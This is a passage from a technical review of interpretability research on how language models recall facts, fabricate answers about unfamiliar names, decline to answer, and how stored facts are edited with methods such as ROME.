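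Cheang and colleagues classed only 16% of Llama's errors as associated, whereas Yu and colleagues classed most errors in two of their three models as extraction failures. But Yu and colleagues' threshold of 320 tokens is easy to meet, while Cheang and colleagues' threshold is so high that many correct answers would also fall below it. An unassociated error may therefore still depend partly on the subject, and neither result is a reliable estimate of how often recall fails at a particular step.

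The steps may also depend on the model's design. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward blocks matter most in GPT-type models, but finds that attention matters more in Qwen models. The training experiment by Kaplan and colleagues doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen result. Their model learned almost no new facts when only its attention weights could change, but the part of a network that learns new facts most easily may not be the part that matters most for recalling old ones.

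### The layer at which an answer appears

In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tracked the hidden state at the final position, from which the model produces its answer. The study used 2,256 factual questions with only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so each answer was correct for many questions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

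At each layer, Rana averaged the hidden states of all the questions to which a model gave the same answer. The average for Argentina, for example, includes every question the model answered with "Argentina", rightly or wrongly. Rana calculated the averages from questions about half of the subjects, then found the nearest average of the same kind for each question about the other half. Readability is the share of these questions for which the nearest average matched the answer the model went on to give.

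| Model | Layer of the jump | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at the jump | Highest readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 of 32 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 26 of 42 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 16 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

In all four models, readability rose sharply in a single layer. Shuffling the answers gave only 6% to 8%. A method that used the spelling of the question and no hidden states reached 11% to 18%, perhaps because some names sound as if they come from a particular country. The jump was 7 to 19 percentage points for sports and 41 to 52 for the other kinds of answer.

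The averages seem to represent the answer, not the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, averages built from one relation, such as people's citizenship, still identified 91% of answers to questions about other relations, such as where a town is. Readability stayed at 94% after Rana removed the directions the model uses to output the names of the answers.

A sudden jump fits the sequence Geva and colleagues proposed, in which attention brings the answer to the final position fairly late. But readability in Llama-3.1-8B rose another 23 points after the jump, so for at least 23% of the questions the hidden state became closest to the model's eventual answer only in later layers.

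Rana also looked at errors where the model recognised the right answer but did not produce it. The paper calls these near misses, even when the wrong answer is not close in meaning to the right one. An error counted as a near miss if the model picked the right answer from four options in at least three of the four orders in which Rana listed them. This was true of 60% of errors in Llama-3.1-8B, 54% in Qwen and 52% in Gemma, but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B. Independent random picks would meet this standard about 5% of the time, so the smallest model may have recognised hardly any of the answers it failed to produce.

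When a model recognised the right answer, that answer's average was typically the nearest or second nearest to the hidden state at the layer of the jump. For other errors, it was typically the fourth to eighth nearest. This ranking separated the two groups about as well as the model's final probabilities did, with scores of 0.75 to 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The model's confidence in its own answer scored 0.49 to 0.66.

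In many of these errors, then, the right answer was a close competitor by the middle of the network, but this does not prove that the model had encoded the exact fact. If a model has stored only that a writer was South American, or guesses this from the name, Argentina and Chile will both be close competitors. The same partial knowledge could also help it pick Argentina from a list with no other South American country.

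### Moving the hidden state to another answer

To test whether the models use these averages, Rana changed the hidden state at one layer and let the model continue:

new state = old state + (average for right answer − average for answer given)

Before the jump, this change corrected at most 1% of errors. 90% of the way through the network, it corrected 97% in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Qwen, 97% in Gemma and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random changes of the same size corrected 2% to 4%.

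Correcting a model with the formula requires already knowing the right answer. The formula also works for wrong answers. Moving the state towards a randomly chosen third answer made the model give that answer in 82% to 95% of cases. The high success rate therefore shows that the averages largely determine the model's answer in its later layers, not that the models had encoded the right answers.

Rana acknowledges that a change so near the end could write the answer directly into the output. The contrast between early and late changes is better evidence that the model uses these states. In Llama-3.2-1B, a change equal to 17% of the hidden state's typical length corrected 36% of errors at the layer of the jump, while a change of 44% corrected at most 4% of errors in earlier layers. Perhaps the answer reaches the final position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there, but Rana has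 not tested this.

### Right answers that a model never produces

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model knows but doesn't output. They gave Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected the model's most likely answer and 1,000 randomly sampled ones, then added the right answer if it was missing.

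They then compared several ways of scoring these answers. One used the probability that the model would produce the answer, and another the probability that it would call the answer true when asked. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that they had trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones using the hidden states. They measured the knowledge that each method revealed as

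K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the methods can differ. The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Answer | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
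| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| K, including two other wrong answers | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 randomly sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition that also required the model to give the listed right answer a probability below 1%. More sampling would rarely help with these questions.

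The probe ranked these answers first, and some of its successes could be luck. The 9% amounts to about one in six of the questions for which every sample was wrong. If a model gave only five different wrong answers to each question, ranking them and the right answer at random would put the right one first just as often. The Volvo question had only four wrong answers, though others probably had many more. But the probe consistently outperformed the other methods across all three models and all four relations.

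The probe also had help that the model lacked when answering, because the probe read hidden states from text that already contained the candidate answer. As with multiple-choice questions, the model could therefore use a link from "Volvo Buses" to the B58 instead of one from the B58 to Volvo Buses.

### From a description to a name

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, ran a test closer to the tip-of-the-tongue experiments. Three small models, the largest being Phi-3-mini, read descriptions of 200 everyday objects and had to name each one. The aim was to find out whether the hidden states after a description already indicated the name, including when the model failed to produce it.

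One measure compared the hidden state after the description with the states for the right name and ten other names. In the best layers, the right name usually ranked at or near the top. A second measure, which inserted the state into another prompt and let the model continue, performed close to chance. Copying the hidden states for the whole description into a prompt with no real description made the right name much more likely, but that is almost the same as supplying the description. Copying a single state from the middle of the network had very little effect.

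The comparison between failed and successful names was also inconclusive. For objects whose correct description the model could still pick from a list, the study compared the hidden states for two differently worded descriptions of each object. In Phi-3-mini, these states matched about as well when the model could not produce the name as when it could. In SmolLM2, they matched less well for the failed names, but that difference did not hold up in further checks. The third model provided only 15 pairs of objects to compare. The study did not run its planned test of first-letter hints.

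### Wrong dates and quantities

The distance between a wrong date or quantity and the right one is easy to measure, but a small distance can be misleading. Suppose a model knows only that a politician was active during a certain 40-year period and picks a year from it at random. If the right year is equally likely to be any year in that period, the guess will be within about five years of it 23% of the time. Wrong dates are evidence of a partly stored date only if they fall closer to the truth than random guesses like these.

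The way a model writes numbers can also produce near misses. Many models write a year in several tokens, and the first digits are easy to guess for any modern event. An error in the last digit then gives a year close to the truth, even if the model has no record of the event's date. A model that swaps the last two digits of 1847 writes 1874, which has the same digits but is 27 years off.

A model's hidden states may contain better estimates than its answers. Cárdenas Piepereit cites a 2026 study by Yuchi and colleagues, who found that probes can recover numerical magnitudes from hidden states more reliably than models output them. This suggests that some numerical errors arise when the model turns a quantity into digits. It does not show that wrong dates cluster around the right ones. Testing that would require comparing a model's errors with plausible guesses about similar events.

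### Why readable information may go unused

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. For example, it may learn that certain spellings are common in Japanese names and predict "Japan" from them, even if the model's later layers don't use them. Later layers may also overwrite the information, or another answer may have more support. In one such case from Rana's results, the averages already identified about a third of the answers one layer before the jump, but changing the state at depths before the jump corrected almost no errors.

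Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this gap in *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode*. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, 500 questions. For each failure, they checked whether the middle layers favoured the first token of the right answer over the first tokens of other answers to the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces.

The right answer was readable in 23% to 43% of failures, depending on the model and the method. A probe trained on random labels still found it in 10% to 15%, so some of these cases would occur by chance. Only 10% to 16% of failures were readable by all three methods tested, so an answer can be readable by one method and not by another.

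At the last layer, what matters is the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor:

margin = score of right token − score of strongest wrong token

Ruscio and Thompson raised the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. This made it the top token in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% for random changes of the same size. The edit worked less often on readable answers than on unreadable ones that had started with a similar margin, although readable answers should have been the easiest to recover if they had nearly won. The difference was 7 to 16 percentage points, but in three of the eight models it could have been due to chance.

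Common words had an advantage in these failures, but this was not the main reason the models answered wrongly. The models' average final state favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of cases and generally favoured more frequent tokens, but removing the direction linked to frequency corrected only 2% to 5% of failures. Using output probabilities, Yeom and colleagues found that the commitment failures they studied differed from comparable correct answers in how the model divided probability among different wordings of the right answer.

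Questions that a model answers correctly in one format but wrongly in another give better evidence that it holds a usable fact. Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 such pairs of prompts per model. About three quarters of the way through the network, they replaced the hidden state at the end of the failing prompt with the one from the successful prompt. The model then began its answer with the right token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when the replacement came from a different question. The later layers could evidently use the information once they received it, so at least part of the failure happened earlier in the network.

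Even then, a model can start with the right token, such as "Adam", and continue to the wrong surname, as it can with first-token cues. When the researchers raised the support for the right first token and let the models continue, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct.

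## Why a model invents an answer about a name it does not know

When a person's name never appeared in a model's training text, the model has no fact about them to recall, and a hint or rewording can help only by luck. It can only decline or make something up. To decline at the right times, it needs an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, and that signal has to affect the answer. Researchers have found such signals in several models, along with cases where a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact.

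### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's hidden states as a sum of fixed directions:

hidden state ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + constant

Each d is a direction and each a is its strength. Training penalises the use of many directions at once, so only a few are active for any one token. Researchers then read the texts that activate a direction and, if they see a pattern, treat the direction as a feature.

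The team asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. For each feature, they compared how often known and unknown names activated it. The features that best separated known from unknown names did so for all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Features in the middle layers separated the two groups most clearly.

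These labels describe what the model could produce, not what it had stored. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model might guess some facts about an unknown name or fail to recall facts it has stored.

To test whether the features affect refusals, the team added one of them to the hidden state:

new state = old state + α × d

The chat version of the smaller model received 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name feature made it decline to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights made it decline much less often than usual. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, although in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

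The added features were about twice as long as the hidden state, so adding them shows the effect of a very strong intervention. Removing the unknown-name feature gives better evidence that the model normally uses it. The sparse autoencoders came from the base model, before any chat training, so the signal for unfamiliar names already existed. Post-training seems to have connected it to refusals.

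The unknown-name feature also reduced later heads' attention to the name, even when the name was famous. These heads normally extract facts about the subject, so a model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may fail to retrieve facts it has stored.

### A default tendency to decline

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced the next steps in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's computation into features and, for one prompt at a time, graphed which features activate or inhibit which others.

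The model completed the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport he plays, the same model apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. The graph for this refusal contains "can't answer" features, which get input from features that are active in any conversation with a user, so the model declines by default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this tendency, while features related to sport push the model to name a sport.

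Michael Jordan's name activates features for known names and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. The model then answers "Basketball". The team tested this account by turning groups of features up or down:

| Question | Usual response | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
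| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Inhibit known-answer features | Sometimes gives words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate unknown-name features | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Activate known-answer features | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | Inhibit known-answer features | Eventually declines |

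The last row shows the only error in the table that the model made without intervention. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and the model credited him with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. The team suggests that the model recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default refusal even though it could not name one of his papers. For Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher, those features stayed inactive and the model declined to answer.

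The explanation is plausible, but it rests on four questions and a single natural error. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which the team takes as a sign that it had found only part of the mechanism. The failed attempt to make the model decline the Jordan question suggests the same. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the model had stored several of Karpathy's papers and failed to recall them.

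A complete account may be a long way off, because the team found that describing even simple responses faithfully takes an overwhelmingly large graph. Such full explanations were long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with AI safety within about 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

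### Familiarity and refusal in other models

Later studies have found signals of familiarity in many models, but these signals do not always lead a model to refuse. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested 12 models on 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. In all four model families, a classifier could separate real names from invented ones using the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. In the models with extra training on Polish text, the classifier's score was also higher for more popular names.

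Of the 12 models, only Gemma-4-12B regularly declined to answer. Qwen3-14B also had a readable signal of whether a name was familiar, but it answered confidently throughout and was right only 16% of the time even on the most popular tenth of the names.

In Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka moved the hidden state along a single familiarity direction at one layer. Pushing it towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%, and pushing it towards "familiar" lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to 0%. The effects were much more symmetrical than in Gemma 2, where the known-name feature did little. But familiarity did not fully explain the refusals. Among well-known athletes, Gemma-4-12B mostly declined to answer about those with low familiarity scores, but among unknown athletes the score barely predicted which questions it would decline.

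A model can also be wrong about a name it recognizes. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small replication in several languages, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Steering the familiarity features still worked on this wrong answer.

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. The model got 235 right and 402 wrong, and declined to answer 147. Every refusal was on a question about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions named a year. On 153 obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, the model was wrong about two thirds of the time and never declined. It seems to have learned to decline when a question includes a recent date rather than when it doesn't know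 the answer.

Kazei then pushed the model's hidden state towards refusal just before the first word of the answer. Most of the replies that had been wrong answers now began like refusals, often with "As", but only about a third became real refusals, and the rest still gave an answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden state worked equally well. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left the right answers intact, which suggests that this direction controls how a reply begins rather than which facts the model can produce.

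This is a reason to be cautious about other steering results. Ferrando and colleagues counted refusals by searching for common phrases, so they may have counted some replies that began with an apology and then answered.

Kazei found no feature for making things up. When Qwen3-1.7B makes up an answer, it seems to be using its ordinary process for answering, but without the fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead seems to refuse by default, with familiar names suppressing the refusal. The two models may differ because their developers trained them differently. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly. Kazei found no mention of a similar step in the reports on Qwen3.

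Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked at the competition between answering and declining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They measured it at the first token of the reply:

margin = score of strongest answering token − score of strongest declining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched the full reply in 98% of cases. The researchers traced the margin to a small group of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, typically about 5% of the network's components. The components that push the model towards answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that push it towards declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

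Strengthening the components that push the models to decline lowered the share of unanswerable questions the models tried to answer from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions they declined from 32% to 42%. A small classifier that read each component's contribution separately cut mistaken refusals to 13% and chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models' own margins did. Some information about whether to answer is evidently lost when the network adds the contributions together.

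Nguyen and colleagues describe fabrication as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Some of their questions have no definite answer for a model to store, so for those the description is true by definition. For others, the prompt leaves out information needed to answer, but a model may have learned the answer in training. The study doesn't cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

### Why training encourages guesses

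These experiments show how a model comes to answer, but they don't explain why training would leave it inclined to guess. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to statistical causes in pretraining and to incentives in post-training.

The statistical argument extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). It uses facts that appear only once in the training text to estimate how many never appear. Suppose the text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20% of further mentions from the same source would concern people who are not in the text. A model could memorise every birthday in the text, even those mentioned only once, and would still have to guess the birthdays of these other people. With 365 possible dates, nearly all of these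 guesses would be wrong.

For facts of this kind, with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error

Here N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them that appear only once. If s is 20% and the calibration error is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million. The minimum therefore gets close to the familiar 20% only with a very large amount of text.

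A model is calibrated, roughly, if its probabilities match how often things are true in the training text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it penalises poor predictions. A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because that answer is rare in ordinary text. Fabrication is therefore avoidable despite the bound. Post-training can teach a model to decline to answer, though this makes it somewhat less calibrated.

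The second argument is that post-training often fails to stop models from inventing answers because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth could give partial credit, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing errors.

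They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than a certain amount confident, t, and charging it t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p exceeds t. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) An answer with a 30% chance of being right now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, and one with an 80% chance scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

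The effect on a whole test can be large. In this invented example, two models know the same 60 answers out of 100. One guesses the other 40 and gets four of them right, and the other declines:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses when unsure | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64 | −44 |
| Declines when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

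This is the main point in the title of the version *Nature* published in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

The calculation proves that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of a given model's guessing is due to scoring. Developers also discourage guessing. Google, for instance, included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2. To measure the effect of scoring, researchers would need to train copies of one model that differ only in the penalty for wrong answers.

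### Storage faults and abstention faults

A fabricated answer can involve two separate faults. In a storage fault, the model never encoded the fact or holds a damaged version of it. In an abstention fault, the model answers when it should decline because it cannot produce the right answer.

In the Batkin example, Claude 3.5 Haiku invented a sport when it was continuing plain text but declined to answer when a user asked the question. The weights were the same both times, so the stored facts were too, and only the tendency to decline had changed. Likewise, the two models in the hypothetical test have stored the same number of answers, but one makes 36 errors and the other none. A high rate of fabrication may therefore reflect a model's willingness to guess more than what it has stored.

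A wrong answer about a person who does not exist cannot come from a storage fault, because there was never a fact to store. The details of an invented answer can still show what else the model has learned. "Pickleball" shows little more than that the model predicted a sport would come next. The paper it credited to Karpathy shows that it linked him with deep learning, much as the parts of an invented reference can come from real papers. Neither answer shows whether the model has stored the fact in question.

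Asking again can help identify why the model answered wrongly. If it says it doesn't know once the prompt allows that answer, the original error involved a failure to abstain, but the fact could be either missing from the model or stored but not recalled. If the model then reliably picks Karpathy's paper from a list of similar ones, its first answer probably combined a failure to recall the fact with a failure to abstain.

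Refusals need the same check, because they don't prove that the model lacks the facts either. Gemma-4-12B declined 24% of questions about well-known names before anyone changed its hidden states, and it may have been able to answer some of them.

Training models to decline more reliably when a name is unfamiliar would also fail to prevent many near misses. A model that answers "Chicago" when asked for Barack Obama's birthplace recognises his name, and Cheang and colleagues found that internal signals detect this kind of error poorly. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature related to uncertainty that separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. But their questions covered both known and unknown names, so the feature may partly reflect familiarity. If models learn to decline when a name is unfamiliar, the remaining errors should more often concern subjects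 they know something about, and those errors are more useful for studying how models store and recall facts.

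## What happens when a stored fact is edited or a failure is repaired

If an error pattern correctly shows why a model got a fact wrong, the repair that matches that cause should work better than the others, so repairs can test the diagnosis. A fact the model never stored has to be supplied from outside, while a better prompt or more time to compute should let the model recall a fact it already holds. The most direct repair is knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer for one chosen fact.

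### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The best-known editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To decide where to edit, they developed causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and they record every hidden state. In the second, they add random noise to the lists of numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state to its value from the first run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that hidden state carries information the answer depends on.

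Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At the same position, restoring feed-forward contributions recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. These results fit the sequence that Geva and colleagues later proposed, in which feed-forward blocks add information about a subject at its last token.

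ROME treats part of one feed-forward block as an associative memory, a matrix W that turns a subject's key into a value. It calculates the key k* for the Space Needle by averaging over short random texts that end with the name. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights:

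new W = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary Wikipedia text. With the new weights, the key k* produces exactly v*. The formula also gives the effect on any other subject, with key k:

change = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Without C, and with keys of equal length, a landmark whose key had a cosine similarity of 0.7 to the Space Needle's would receive 70% of the change. The same interference could let a fact about Bergadena disturb one about Milan. C reduces this interference by giving less weight to directions that many keys share.

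Meng and colleagues tested the method on false statements from a collection they called CounterFact. They measured success by how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, and generalisation by how often this also happened with other wordings. To measure damage to neighbours, they checked whether the true answer still beat the new one for similar subjects, such as other places in Seattle. The results for GPT-2 XL were:

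| Method | New answer preferred, original wording | New answer preferred, other wordings | True answer preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer, with limited weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND, a network trained to make edits | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

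Only ROME did well on all three measures, but an edit works in only one direction. Changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about Seattle's famous landmark, which needs a second edit. This suggests that the two directions of a fact depend on at least partly separate weights. Multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse could not show whether they do.

### Whether the traced location matters

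If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing the fact should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They traced each fact, then edited it at several layers and measured how much each edit raised the probability of the new answer.

The tracing results hardly predicted editing success. At most layers the correlation was close to zero, and at layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, it was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

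Part of the reason is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

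An edit at one layer may override information that other layers supply. This is plausible because a hidden state is a running total of what the layers add, so a large enough addition can outweigh the rest. In Rana's experiments, moving hidden states also made models give almost any chosen answer, true or false.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthens this objection. It presents a way to find the best possible edit at a given location and describes a case in which the best edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the whole model. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence that the fault was in the repaired part.

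The traced location can also change with the wording of the prompt or with further training. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. *Moir* (2026), which still uses tracing to choose where to edit, found that the most important layer in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

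How well tracing predicts the best layers to edit seems to depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

Where an edit is made may matter more for whether the old fact survives than for whether the answer changes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) edited which sport three models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion weights, associated with 16 or 64 athletes. It compared fine-tuning different parts of each network, including what it calls the fact-lookup layers, where a probe's accuracy at reading an athlete's sport rose fastest.

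Edits to these layers held up better. The models were less likely to pick the old sport from a list. When the researchers retrained the models on the original answers for half of the edited facts, the original answers for the other half were also less likely to return. Edits to parts chosen by causal tracing often did no better than edits to the whole model. Guo and colleagues argue that tracing tends to pick out the components that extract an answer. Changing those can stop the model from giving a fact in response to one kind of question while leaving the fact readable elsewhere in the network.

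Editing smaller parts of the model may also help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual units instead of whole layers. It reports more successful edits than methods based on causal tracing, which often changed similar facts that should have stayed the same.

### Errors that edits cause

After an edit, researchers know exactly which fact changed, so the new errors can show which other facts depended on the same weights. Some other facts should change with the edited one. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, the model should also say that Prince is that man's brother, but its answer about who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

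In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) wrote tests of such consequences for 4,000 edits. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model had known the original answer. Three editing methods, including ROME, averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy, depending on the model and the set of facts.

After an edit, models gave the new answer at least 87% of the time when a question used another name for the same subject, such as Prince's full name. But GPT-2 edited with ROME correctly answered only 26.5% of questions about the new fact's logical implications, and it kept only 37.6% of the other facts about the same subject that should not have changed.

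This damage looks far worse than in ROME's original tests, probably because those tests asked about subjects other than the edited one. ROME's key represents the subject but not the relation, so the new value can affect any question about Prince, including one about his mother. ROME penalizes changes to the completion of "Prince is a", but this may preserve only what kind of thing he is, not details like who his mother was.

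The wrong answers weakly support this explanation. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME. Depending on the model, only 20.5% to 27% of the failures were the old answer. The rest were responses like "unknown", new wrong answers or unrelated text. If the edit had left the other facts unchanged, old answers should have been more common. However, some tests covered facts that should not change, and for those the old answer is correct, so it can't appear among the failures.

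Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a measure that predicts which implications will update. For each fact, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which the weights would have to change to make the answer more probable. They then compared the edited fact with each related one:

similarity = cos(gradient for the edited fact, gradient for the related fact)

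The related fact updated better when the gradients were more similar, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The results form two clusters, which the researchers attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so the difference between the clusters may explain part of the correlation.

In one example, an edit changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship in the model to Syrian. When asked about his language, the model should then have answered "Arabic", but it tended to answer "Syria". It also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so an edit that made one more likely also made the other more likely, when it should have made it less likely.

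Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between gradient similarity and which facts change when they shouldn't, although interference would predict one. They caution that even their positive results don't establish a cause. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) nevertheless attributes unwanted changes mainly to closeness in the model's internal representations.

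Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) examined those representations directly in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three separate rings and trained a small model on facts about which entity was one to four steps from another in a given ring. The model learned 94% to 99% of the facts, and its hidden states also formed rings.

The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct answer with another entity from the same ring. When the new answer was one step from the old one, accuracy on facts about a different ring fell by about 2 percentage points. At two steps it fell by 67 points, and at three or four by about 75. The rings of hidden states also became more distorted as the distance grew. Even edits that corrected a mistake the model had made in training lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average.

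Llama 3 8B showed a milder version of the same effect. Nishi and colleagues edited its answers to questions such as which month comes eight months after January, shifting each answer by one, two or three months. Larger shifts did more damage to the ring that the months formed in the model's hidden states and lowered the model's score more on a general reasoning test.

These results suggest that correcting a near miss could do less harm than correcting an answer that is further off. Replacing "Happy Mondays" with "Oasis" might be a small change, because the two bands probably have similar representations. But most facts don't form a ring in which moving one entity disturbs the order of all the others. A more distant answer may also require a larger change to the weights, and the size of that change could explain some of the damage.

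### Editing under realistic conditions

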